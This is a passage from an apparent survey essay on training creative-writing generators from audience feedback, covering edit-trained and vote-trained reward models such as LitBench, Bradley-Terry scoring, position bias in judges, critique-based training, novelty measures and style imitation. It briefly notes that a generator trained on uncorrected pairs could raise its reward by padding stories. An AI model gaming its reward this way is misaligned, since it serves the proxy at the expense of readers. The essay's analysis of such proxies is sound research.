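|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts (Synthetic Mirror) | Experts | 99.8 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
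| AI texts with each other and with human texts (Art or Artifice) | Experts | 80.6 | 72.6 | 68.1 |
| AI drafts and edited drafts (LAMP) | Experts | 72.6 | 56.5 | 54.2 |
| Two human texts (Style Mimic) | Experts | 67.3 | 47.3 | 34.0 |
| Two AI texts (LM Arena) | Crowd | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| Average | | 74.3 | 65.0 | 60.5 |

The 74.3 per cent average overstates the model's ability. On Synthetic Mirror, the human text is always the better one, so a program that only recognises AI text gets a perfect score. Without that collection, the average falls to 68 per cent. The result for two human texts is more impressive, since the model had trained only on AI drafts and their edited versions. The model learned something about what professionals like from their edits, but it did no better than chance at predicting the votes of visitors to a chatbot website.

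For a more direct check, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked nine professional writers to rank three versions of each of 100 texts: a language model's first draft, a revision picked at random and the revision that the reward model scored highest. The highest-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26. Overall, the writers preferred the higher-scoring version 66 per cent of the time. An individual writer chose it only 55 per cent of the time when two versions scored within half a point of each other, but 80 per cent of the time when the gap was more than three points. The scores also reflected small improvements, with the median rising by 0.2 each time the researchers applied another of the professional edits to a paragraph.

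What a model can learn from edits depends on the original draft. The writers changed phrases, clauses and sentences, so the reward model learned mainly about faults at that scale. The researchers had to add 180 paragraphs of human writing to its training data before using it to score published authors. Line edits could make the rocking-chair story shorter and sharper, but they are unlikely to replace the widow with a man practising chest compressions on a cushion.

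### Turning comments into revisions

A comment can ask for a large change. The simplest way to use a comment is to put it in the prompt with the draft and have the generator write a new version. This doesn't change the generator's parameters, so the generator will make the same mistake on the next prompt unless that prompt also includes the comment.

*AI and Feedback*, by Corneli and Jordanous, models this kind of exchange between programs on the writers' workshop. The author presents a piece, listens to the critics' observations and suggestions, then asks questions and reflects on the replies. In an invented dialogue, one program reads out a poem in which a malevolent spectre hovers behind the speaker and "It must be his birthday". One critic thinks the birthday spoils the spooky effect, while another thinks it is meant to be funny. The author's questions matter because the comments conflict,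 and a program that obeyed both would make no progress. The paper is a plan for such a system and doesn't test whether the poems would improve.

Comments can also change the generator itself. *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies generators that recommend products. Its opening example is a reader who likes fantasy and adventure. One system recommends books about finance, and another recommends fantasy novels that the reader has already finished. Both get the same low score, although the first should move towards fantasy and the second should recommend fantasy the reader hasn't read. With only the score, each system has to learn this by trial and error.

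Their method adds feedback to the search. The generator proposes several items, and a language model simulating the user rates and briefly reviews each one, based on the user's history. The generator then tries again with the reviews in its prompt. The method scores both rounds of proposals by whether they match the item the real user chose next. Training makes the generator more likely to produce the successful revisions from the original prompt, which contains no review. The simulated user is not needed after training.

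The generator would rarely have produced some of these revisions without help, so it might learn little from them in ordinary training. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the probability p of each token in a revision with p/(p + γ), where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.1, a token with a probability of 0.01 counts as 0.09, about nine times as much, while one with a probability of 0.5 counts as 0.83, less than twice as much.

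On three sets of Amazon reviews, the method made recommendations more accurate and ranked them better. The comments came from a simulated user and the score from recorded behaviour, so the experiment shows that comments can guide a generator's search but doesn't show that people liked the results more. For the neighbours' story, the equivalent would be to revise the ending in response to a reader's comment, collect votes on both versions, and train the generator to write the preferred version from the original prompt.

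### What makes a comment useful

Comments from skilled readers are expensive, and those from language models are often too vague to act on. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) trains models to write better comments. It aims for comments that address the story's most serious problem (priority), would not fit just any story (specificity), and would improve the story if followed (actionability).

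The researchers used people's existing ratings of 1,920 comments on short stories to train a reward model for each quality. The models' predictions correlated strongly with people's ratings for specificity (.87), less so for actionability (.65) and least for priority (.54). The language model then wrote eight comments on each story, and reinforcement learning favoured those with the highest average score across the three reward models. This training needed no examples of ideal comments and no revised stories.

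Five people with experience of writing or editing rated 600 comments from 1 to 5. The first three rows are versions of Gemma, a small open model from Google, and the last is a closed Google model from 2025:

| Who wrote the comments | Priority | Specificity | Actionability | Constructive overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 4.23 | 4.81 | 3.70 | 3.55 |
| Gemma, trained on all three qualities | 4.24 | 4.85 | 3.96 | 3.69 |
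| Gemma, trained on actionability only | 4.45 | 4.90 | 4.11 | 4.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.61 | 4.40 | 3.59 | 3.19 |

Training on actionability alone worked best, even for priority, probably because the priority scores were the least accurate, so including them added noise. In a separate test, language models acting as judges ranked the version trained on priority alone last of eight on two of the three story collections. That version had the highest automatic priority scores, which suggests that naming the biggest problem is not much use without a way to fix it.

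The raters agreed only modestly, and nobody revised a story to see whether the advice worked, so actionability here means that a comment looks helpful. Stahl and colleagues also did not reward accuracy, so a comment could confidently recommend fixing something that was never wrong. They report that such serious failures seemed rare. Of the comments from the version trained on all three qualities, 2.8 per cent received the lowest overall rating, compared with 10.7 per cent of Gemini's.

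### When the reasons are not the real ones

Even a clearly worded comment can give the wrong reason for a reaction, because people often don't know why they like something. Jennings cites research in which people explained why they preferred one of several identical products. He also points to the halo effect, in which an opinion about one aspect of a person influences opinions about the others, usually without anyone noticing. People also invent reasons when the true ones would be embarrassing. A reader whose own child has been in hospital may love the cushion story for that reason but praise its pacing. A generator that took the comment literally would learn to imitate the pacing.

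Jennings adds that a reason can shape later judgments even if it was wrong when the person gave it, which is part of his account of how a system might develop its own standards. This also means that invented reasons can sometimes be useful for training. The writers who edited paragraphs for Chakrabarty and colleagues did not record their reasons, so the researchers had a language model supply plausible ones, guided by a few examples from two professional writers. Adding these reasons to the training data raised one large model's average accuracy from 57.6 to 70.2 per cent. The model that reached 74.3 per cent was much smaller and used no reasons.

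A developer can test a stated reason by turning it into a correction. If a reader says that the ending explains too much, the developer can cut the explanation, leave everything else alone and show both versions to new readers. If the votes stay the same, the reason was wrong or incomplete. Martín, Frantz and Pachet, also in *AI and Feedback*, ran a similar experiment with people. Sixty-six participants wrote eight-bar songs, and some received suggestions from others. Each suggestion changed up to two bars and could include a written explanation. The composers accepted or rejected the changes, while a control group revised their songs without help. Listeners then rated the original and revised songs without knowing which was which. Preliminary results suggest that the suggestions improved the songs, but the explanations were optional and always came with changed notes, so the experiment can't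 show how much the explanations contributed.

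## Preference data and reward models

To train a generator on audience reactions, a developer usually converts them into preference pairs and trains a reward model to predict which item in each pair was preferred. Either step can distort what the reactions show. A pair may record which story appeared first or was longer instead of which one people liked, and a reward model will learn those patterns as readily as it learns people's actual preferences.

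### Why compare instead of rate

Readers agree poorly when they score stories, although asking for scores is the simplest way to find out how good a story is. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) reports scores from three raters for each of 100 pieces of creative writing. Their agreement was .23 for craft and .04 for originality, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

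Some of this is probably because people use the scale differently. Suppose a generous reader would give the cushion story 9 and the rocking-chair story 7, while a strict reader would give them 6 and 4. Both prefer the cushion story. But if the generous reader sees only the rocking-chair story and the strict reader sees only the cushion story, the rocking-chair story scores higher, 7 to 6. A comparison avoids this because the same person judges both stories. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, add that "8 out of 10" is ambiguous without a fixed reference, and that comparing two texts written for the same prompt removes the effect of the prompt's difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes comparisons as often easier and more reliable than numerical scores.

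Marks are more useful when averaged. In the rating study, each of 50 matched pairs contained one text written from complete instructions and one written from instructions that arrived in pieces. The text written from complete instructions had the higher average mark for craft in 34 pairs and the lower in 10, with six ties. Comparisons also lose information, because a preference pair doesn't record whether the winner was brilliant or just less dull than the other text.

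### From votes to pairs

Readers on r/WritingPrompts upvote the stories they like rather than rating or comparing them. The site shows each story's vote total, which depends partly on factors other than its quality. A story posted in the morning has had more readers by evening than one posted at lunchtime. Prompts on popular topics also attract more readers, so a mediocre story about dragons may have 300 votes and an excellent one about a lighthouse only 40. Longer stories tend to get more votes too.

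LitBench, the collection by Fein and colleagues, shows how a developer can get usable pairs out of such totals. It compares stories written for the same prompt, which takes care of the dragons and the lighthouse, and applies these rules:

- Each story has at least 10 upvotes, at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens.
- The winner leads by at least 25 per cent of its own total.
- The winner appeared later than the loser.
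- Across the whole collection, the longer story wins as often as the shorter one.

The first two rules remove pairs in which a few stray votes could have decided the result. A winner needs 14 votes against a story with 10, because 13 would give it a lead of only 23 per cent.

The third rule accounts for exposure by requiring the story with more votes to have been posted later. If a story posted at noon has 600 votes and one posted at nine that morning has 400, LitBench keeps the pair. The noon story leads by 200 votes, or 33 per cent of 600, despite having had three hours less to collect them. If the posting times were swapped, LitBench would drop the pair because the head start might explain the lead. The earlier story may well have been the better one, so the rule discards some sound evidence along with the doubtful kind. That loss is acceptable on a forum with over a million stories.

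Before the researchers applied the last rule, the longer story won 65 per cent of the pairs. To correct this, they sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often in each group. If 65 winners were about 200 words longer than their rivals and 35 were about 200 words shorter, they would remove 30 of the 65. This may also remove some real preference, since readers can like a longer story because more happens in it. But a generator trained on the uncorrected pairs could raise its score by padding its stories.

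This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards. Because the test stories were recent, the models under test were less likely to have been pre-trained on them.

### What the votes reward

One LitBench prompt asked for a story with a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning entry, a woman draws back velvet curtains, sings, bows to thunderous applause, then reaches for the shampoo. In the losing entry, Satan defeats God and smears the blood on the walls of a white room in an asylum. Both stories keep to the limit and have a twist. The winner switches between past and present tense, so grammatical correctness probably doesn't explain the votes.

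Fein and colleagues had a language model describe the differences between paired stories using 32 features, then trained a simple model to predict the winners from those features. It was right for 61.2 per cent of pairs it had not seen. Inner reflection, stories about storytelling, witty or dark dialogue and warm family relationships counted in a story's favour. Long passages of world-building, vivid descriptions of pain and, most of all, first-person narration that stayed focused on the narrator counted against it. Some of these features reflect skill, but others, such as warm family relationships, reflect subject matter, so pairing stories by prompt doesn't entirely remove the influence of topic.

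The rules also can't remove the effects of an author's reputation and other social influences on voting. In their 2025 preprint, Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that the collection reflects what those groups agree on.

### Whether the filtering worked

To test the filtering rules, the researchers trained small reward models on less carefully filtered pairs. Accuracy on the test pairs levelled off at about 65 per cent without the posting-time rule, and at about 70 per cent with that rule but no length balancing. In the second case, the model usually picked the longer story. Models trained on the fully filtered pairs did better than both, even though the less filtered sets were much larger, at 395,000 and 1.03 million pairs.

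The test somewhat favours the full set of rules, because the researchers used the same rules to build the test pairs. A preference for long stories doesn't help on a test that balances length, even if readers share it. New stories are therefore a fairer test. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models, wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. Forty-six people in the United States and Britain then compared the stories that the best reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair.

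In the preprint, they chose the high-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the low-scoring one 41 per cent. The final version, published in 2026, reports 56.4 and 43.6 per cent. The best untrained judge did no better than chance. So the reward model had learned something that carries over to new stories, but not much, because the highest- and lowest-scoring stories in a group of 64 should be the easiest to tell apart.

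Fein and colleagues also tested their best reward model on the five collections that Chakrabarty and colleagues had used for their edit-trained model. It agreed with experts on 66.8 per cent of pairs of human texts, about as often as the edit-trained model. Its agreement was far below the edit-trained model's when it compared AI drafts with edited drafts (47.8 per cent) and human texts with AI texts (50.2 per cent). Its training stories all date from before 2023, so few of them could have been machine-written, and the model had little chance to learn what readers dislike about machine prose. This is a serious gap in a reward model meant for training a generator, because all the text it scores will be machine-written.

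### From pairs to scores

A preference pair records only that one story won. To get a score for each story, developers mostly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every work a hidden score, r, and makes the chance of winning depend on the difference:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the cushion story scores 1.2 and the rocking-chair story 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the cushion has a 69 per cent chance of winning. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

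−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Here it comes to −log 0.69, or 0.37. Had readers chosen the rocking chair instead, it would be −log 0.31, or 1.17. The model pays more for being wrong, and more still for being wrong with confidence:

| Winner's score minus loser's score | Predicted chance of that result | Loss | Pull on the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 0.37 | 0.31 |
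| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 31% | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| −3.0 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column is 1 − σ(gap), the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that close pairs change the model more than pairs it has already separated with confidence. Pairs that the model scores in the opposite order to their labels change it most, so bad labels are especially harmful. Suppose a story won only because of its head start, and the model had rightly scored it 3 points below its rival. That pair would change the model about twenty times as much as it would have with the correct label, and in the wrong direction.

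To build a reward model, a developer takes a pre-trained language model, removes the part that predicts the next token, and adds a layer that converts the model's final internal state into a single number. Fein and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters on their preference pairs. They applied logistic regression, a standard way of predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to the difference in score within each pair.

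A score has no meaning on its own. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69 per cent as 1.2 and 0.4, because only the difference matters. Each training pair contains two texts written for the same prompt, so a ghost story's 1.2 and a limerick's 0.9 don't show that the ghost story is better.

The formula also gives the score gap implied by a set of votes. If eighty-five readers out of a hundred prefer the cushion and the developer trains on every vote, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.73, where σ is 0.85. If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, as LitBench does, the loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so training treats an 85 per cent win the same as a narrow one. Readers preferred the high-scoring machine-written stories 56.4 per cent of the time, which implies a gap of only 0.26 between the best and worst of 64.

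### What one number leaves out

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several weaknesses of the formula. The formula cannot record a tie, and it gives a work the same score whatever the alternatives were. It also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A must beat C. A group's preferences can break this assumption. If three readers rank three stories ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce all three majority preferences.

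A reward model combines every quality of a work into one score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the preference label doesn't record which quality decided the result. If the winning stories in the training pairs also happen to contain more dialogue, the model can lower its loss by rewarding dialogue, and nothing in the formula would correct this.

As partial remedies, developers can require a minimum gap between winner and loser, subtract a penalty for length, or train separate scores for separate qualities. With separate scores, someone must still decide how to weigh surprise against tenderness. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats a reward model as a proxy that developers train from comparisons, rather than an absolute measure.

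### Scores, verdicts and untrained judges

Not every reward model produces a score. Three kinds of system do the same job in most experiments:

- A scoring model reads one work at a time and gives it a number, usually by the Bradley-Terry method.
- A verdict-writing model reads two works together and writes "A" or "B", sometimes after an explanation. Researchers call it a generative reward model. It has trained on preference pairs, like a scoring model.
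- An untrained model judge also compares two works, but it is a general language model working from instructions, with no training on pairs.

Fein and colleagues tested all three on LitBench:

| System | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|
| Scoring model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | 78% |
| Verdict-writing model, verdict only | 78% |
| Verdict-writing model, explanation first | 72% |
| Untrained judge: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% |
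| Untrained judge: GPT-4.1 | 70% |
| Untrained judge: Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 58% |

The comparison was fair to the untrained judges, because the researchers wrote six sets of instructions, tested them on 500 pairs and kept the best for each family of models. Some sets had the judges consider imagery and tension, and others only had them predict which story would get more upvotes. Even so, training on the right pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 58 to 78 per cent, above the score of a far stronger general model. The judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better without training.

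Among models that wrote only a letter, those with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones. Models this small need little enough computing power for other researchers to use them as a measuring tool. In *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the LitBench pairs with a single consumer graphics card and used its choices as one measure of creativity. They relied on Fein and colleagues' finding of over 75 per cent agreement, which was based on stories written by people on Reddit.

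The choice between scores and verdicts also affects how much computation is needed. A scoring model can rank 64 stories by reading each one once. A verdict-writing model would need 2,016 comparisons to cover every pair, or 63 for a knockout tournament. *CAMEL* (2026) describes scoring models as efficient and stable but hard to interpret, while the computation needed for a written verdict grows with every token of explanation. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) criticizes systems like LitBench's for failing to explain why one story is better.

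Systems that compare two texts can also favour one because of its position. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in several models in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. On one test of instruction following, the verdict-writing model RRM-7B scored 75.8 per cent with the texts in one order and 29.6 per cent with the order reversed. Scoring models can't have this bias because they process each text separately. Developers can reduce it in comparison models by shuffling the order during training, or by running each comparison in both orders and averaging the results.

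Scoring models also have an advantage when a request calls for a particular style. For *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) collected four answers in different styles to the same request, then rewrote the request so that only one answer fitted. On writing tasks, the best scoring model scored the right answer higher in 67.7 per cent of pairs. An untrained 7-billion-parameter judge was right in 53.1 per cent of pairs when it saw the answers together, and 33.0 per cent when it marked each one separately. This second figure is below chance, probably because separate marks often tie and the test counts a tie as an error. Pairwise accuracy overstates how well all of these systems perform, though. The best scoring model ranked the right answer above all three others only 45.2 per cent of the time.

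### The dispute over reasoning first

In LitBench, asking a trained model to explain itself before giving a verdict lowered its accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent. In *Beyond Correctness*, reasoning first appeared to help. The paper's benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs without obvious errors. Four scoring models averaged 52.7 per cent on it and 14 untrained judges averaged 53.9, both close to guessing. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which reasons before writing its verdict, reached 81.8 per cent in English and 73.3 in Chinese. *Beyond Correctness* suggests that judging subjective quality may require such intermediate reasoning.

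Fein and colleagues ran the better test of that idea. They trained models on the same stories with and without explanations, so they could see what the explanations changed. The models tested on WritingPreferenceBench differ in size, training data and purpose. For example, Nvidia built one of the four scoring models, AceMath, for mathematics. A model's success on the benchmark could therefore come from any of these differences.

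The results for the other reasoning models on WritingPreferenceBench don't support the idea either. Two models closely related to the winner scored 56.8 and 62.5 per cent in English, while RM-Mistral-7B, a scoring model, got 62.6. Among the untrained judges, those with reasoning abilities did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, scored 48.1 per cent in English, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no such mode, scored 68.7.

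The case for reasoning therefore rests on one model, and Xu and colleagues report a score for it on the same benchmark that is 22 points lower, at 59.8 per cent. Their figures for several other models exactly match the English results in *Beyond Correctness*. Different settings might explain some of the gap, and so might the order of the texts, since the original account of the procedure doesn't mention reversing it.

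The original results also show smaller signs of error. Two scoring models, AceMath and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving one of them out would only raise the scoring models' average from 52.7 to 53.5 per cent. The winner's 85.9 per cent on English scripts is harder to explain. Almost every other score in that column fits a set of 23 pairs, but 85.9 falls between the scores for 19 correct (82.6 per cent) and 20 correct (87.0 per cent). It may be an average of several runs, or a mistake.

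*Beyond Correctness* also emphasizes that the models are unstable across genres, with one scoring 18.2 per cent on Chinese poetry and 61.5 per cent on Chinese role-playing. But the poetry scores are nearly all multiples of one eleventh, so 18.2 per cent probably means two right out of eleven. Chance alone produces large differences in scores when there are so few examples.

### Why explaining can hurt

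The 81.8 per cent figure is in doubt, so the fall in LitBench is the result that needs explaining. One likely cause is that GPT-4.1 wrote the explanations, and it agreed with the voters only 70 per cent of the time when used as a judge. A model trained to imitate those explanations reached 72 per cent, close to GPT-4.1's own rate. The models that gave explanations improved with size, reaching 74 per cent.

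The effect of reasoning may also depend on the task. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) found that reasoning before deciding helped model judges when there was something to check, such as the steps of a calculation or a piece of code, but hurt when it widened the question and brought in irrelevant considerations. A story has few steps to check and many possible considerations. A judge listing merits might credit the rocking-chair story for its clear structure and its message about city life, neither of which moved the readers. In Fein and colleagues' analysis, verdicts were right more often when the explanation discussed the plot, but most other features of the explanations made little difference.

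The labels also differ. Reddit voters reacted to a story, while WritingPreferenceBench's annotators had eight hours of training and followed a written scoring guide. Explicit reasoning might match the annotators' judgments better than the voters', but nobody has tested this by collecting both kinds of label for the same stories.

### Training the reasoning itself

Newer work suggests that how a model learns to reason matters more than whether it reasons. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of verdicts as a training signal. A verdict has only two possible answers, so a model that guesses is right half the time, and training then rewards whatever reasoning came before the correct guess. A model could pick the cushion story because the narrator makes tea, which happens in the other story, and still receive the full reward if the pick is correct.

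Their remedy is to check the critique as well. They had people's written critiques for 12,000 of 60,000 pairs. A language model turned these into key points that a good critique should cover, and a second model learned to produce such points for the remaining pairs. A critique's quality, q, depends on how many points it covers correctly (m), misses (u) or gets wrong (e):

q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e).

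With three points right, one missing and one wrong, q is 6/9, or 0.67. A wrong verdict in the proper format earns 0, and a right one earns 1 plus a bonus proportional to q. If every attempt at a pair fails, the model gets a list of the points it missed or misread, but not the correct verdict, and tries again.

Li and colleagues compared this with other ways of training the same two models. These are the results on LitBench, in per cent:

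| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.8 | 67.0 |
| Imitating human critiques | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| Rewarding right verdicts | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| Preference optimisation | 64.3 | 69.3 |
| Rewarding right verdicts and sound critiques | 65.7 | 69.6 |

Imitating critiques made both models worse, even though people had written them. Imitating GPT-4.1's explanations had the same effect in LitBench. This may be partly because the critiques came from a general collection and not from story readers. Adding a bonus for sound critiques helped, but Gemma scored only 0.3 points higher than with ordinary preference optimisation. UltraRM-13B, an older scoring model, did slightly better than all of these versions, at 69.8 per cent. The bonus had a clearer effect on the critiques themselves: on a separate collection of general requests, 17.1 per cent of right verdicts rested on unreliable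 critiques, compared with 25.8 per cent for a version trained without it.

All of these scores are well below the 78 per cent achieved by models trained only on stories. LitBench was one part of a mixture that also covered code, mathematics and safety. The right training pairs still seem to matter more for judging stories than the quality of the reasoning.

### Writing the criteria first

A model can also reason about the request before it looks at the texts. Xu and colleagues train one model to write a rubric for each prompt and another to judge two texts by it. They alternate between the two, first rewarding the judge for verdicts that match people's preferences, then rewarding the rubric writer when its rubric leads the judge to the right verdict. Without training on WritingPreferenceBench's texts, the pair reached 63.2 per cent on the benchmark, the best result in a comparison that left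 out some stronger untrained judges. *Beyond Correctness* reports 65.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68.7 per cent for Doubao-1.5-Pro on the English pairs.

Wei and colleagues combine this approach with training on stories. Their model first writes criteria to suit the request, then chooses between the two texts. The criteria might be atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. They trained the model on the LitBench pairs and about 6,000 examples of short blessings, swapping the order of the texts half the time. The largest version, with 8 billion parameters, reached 80.7 per cent on LitBench, compared with 68.8 per cent before training. A version with 1.7 billion parameters reached 77.6 per cent.

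Wei and colleagues describe these figures as agreement with other companies' model judges, not with voters. But their scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and four other judges are identical to those that Fein and colleagues measured against Reddit votes, so the description is probably a mistake. If so, 80.7 per cent is the highest of these LitBench results, and it comes from a model that writes criteria based on the request before giving its verdict. Such criteria constrain a judge more than a free discussion of two stories does, which could explain why they don't reduce agreement as GPT-4.1's explanations did. However, the experiment has no version without the criteria, and it starts from newer base models than LitBench used, so the criteria may not account for the gain of 2.7 points.

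## What comparison with existing works adds

A preference pair doesn't show how good the winning story is, or whether many writers have already told it. To find out, a developer has to compare the story with similar works. For the neighbours' story, these might be published short stories of similar length about life in cities. A limerick or a long novel about the same neighbours would be a poor comparison, because readers want different things from those forms.

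Developers use existing works as examples for a generator to learn from, as a baseline for measuring how new its output is, and as a standard that its output has to beat. These uses can conflict, because a generator that stays close to its examples produces less new material.

### The inspiring set

Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, calls the works that influenced a program's construction its inspiring set. These may be examples the designer knew, works the designer wanted the program to reproduce, or a collection the program draws on as it runs. The survey *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) applies the term to works used in training or generation. For a current language model, this set contains trillions of tokens, so nobody can list it in full.

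Ritchie scores each output from 0 to 1 on typicality, which is how far it is an example of its kind, and on value, which is how good an example it is. The scores usually come from human judges. JAPE, for instance, is a program that generates punning riddles, such as one that crosses a monkey with a peach to get an "ape-ricot". Schoolchildren judged both whether each riddle was a joke and how funny it was.

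Ritchie infers a work's novelty from its low typicality, which shows that it departs from the norms of the form, and from its absence from the inspiring set, which shows that it departs from the material the program was built from. Judges who rated originality directly would compare the work with everything they had ever read, but Ritchie mainly wanted to know whether the program had gone beyond that starting material.

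Suppose a generator writes 100 stories. Readers value 30 of them, but 12 of those 30 are copies of stories in the inspiring set. If R is the whole output, V the valued output and I the inspiring set, then

|V| / |R| = 30/100, and |V − I| / |R| = 18/100.

Thirty per cent of the stories are good, but only 18 per cent are both good and new to the program. In *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*, Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001) call the valued works that are new to the program, V − I, the creative set. They also use this set to check whether a designer has rigged a program to reproduce known works. They remove one piece of the program's knowledge, then divide the number of known valued works lost by the number of new ones lost. If six known works and two new ones disappear, the ratio is 3. A ratio above 1 suggests that the knowledge served mainly to reproduce old works. They call such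 a program "fine-tuned", a term that here does not refer to further training.

Reproducing known works can be a failure, but one of Ritchie's 18 criteria rewards it, because a program that rediscovers good works by its own method has shown that the method can produce good works.

### A copy and a random string

Neither similarity to good work nor novelty is enough on its own to judge an output. If a generator returns an admired short story word for word, the output is as similar to good work as possible and readers may love it, but they already had it. If it returns 1,000 random characters, the string is new by both of Ritchie's tests, because no library contains it and it resembles no known form, but nobody wants to read it.

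*CreativeBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests solutions by running them, calculates creativity as the average of quality times novelty, with quality between 0 and 1 and novelty between 0 and 3. A perfect copy scores 1 × 0 and random characters score 0 × 3, so both get 0. On a sample of solutions, its rankings correlated at .78 with experts' rankings.

For stories, the quality score would have to come from an audience, because nobody can run a story to see whether it works. Multiplying quality by novelty also lets novelty make up for poor quality. A strange story with quality 0.5 and novelty 3 would score 1.5 and beat an excellent one with quality 1 and novelty 1.4.

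Novelty is hard to measure. The usual method is to calculate a work's distance from earlier works, but a distant work can still be predictable. *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-creativity* (2018) illustrates this with the points (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). The point (10, 100) is far from all four, yet anyone who has noticed that the second number is the square of the first could predict it. A story about a widower, a sewing machine and a pot of coffee could likewise follow exactly the same pattern as the rocking-chair story while sharing few words with it. Measuring how badly a model predicts a work avoids this problem, but shuffled words would also score as novel because they are hard to predict.

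A novelty measure is better at detecting copies than at finding good stories. To write a good new story, a generator has to learn something from existing works that it can apply to different material.

### Learning from an author's complete works

A generator could, for example, learn style this way. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared how well 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and three language models from 2024 could imitate an author's style. The writers imitated passages by 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in up to 450 words. For each author, they received 20 excerpts, a description of the style and a detailed account of what happens in the original passage. The models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions.

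The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had a language model describe the events in each one. They then trained each copy to write the passages from their descriptions.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. These are the shares of comparisons that the machine passage won:

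| Who judged, and on what | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality of the writing | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality of the writing | 57% | 70% |

The paper's headline figures are odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. An odds ratio of 8.16 for the trained writers' judgment of style corresponds to winning 74 per cent of comparisons, or odds of nearly three to one. The table's first column gives the other odds ratios converted in the same way.

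The prompted models had 20 excerpts to imitate, so the contrast suggests that the fine-tuned models learned something from training on the books that the prompted models did not get from samples. But the comparison is imperfect because the first column averages three models and 50 authors, while the second covers one model and 30 authors. GPT-4o also corrected grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned passages before anyone judged them. Each fine-tuned model supplied only one passage, so the result for any single author is weak evidence. Newer models may also imitate better from samples alone.

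Part of the gain came from removing the habits of machine prose. An AI detector flagged 97 per cent of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers tended to reject prompted passages with high detector scores, and clichés accounted for about 16 per cent of that effect, but almost none of it after fine-tuning. General readers did not penalise passages with high scores before or after fine-tuning. The researchers had two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami, but the amount of training text made no clear difference, so a couple of books may be enough to replace a chatbot's usual style.

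The preference did not depend on copied sentences. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the original passages out of the training data, regenerated any passage that repeated the original's wording, and checked the results by hand. They measured overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Scores ranged from .16 to .23, where 1 means identical. Because the researchers removed copies, their study can't show how often such models would copy if nobody checked. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on an author's books can make a model reproduce text it memorised in earlier training, even from books by other authors.

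The fine-tuned models took their events from the originals, because the instructions described who does what and in which order. The human writers worked from the same descriptions, so the contest was fair in that respect, but neither side had to invent a plot. A model trained this way might write the rocking-chair story beautifully in the style of Annie Ernaux if given the plot, but not come up with the man with the cushion on its own.

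### Turning human stories into preference pairs

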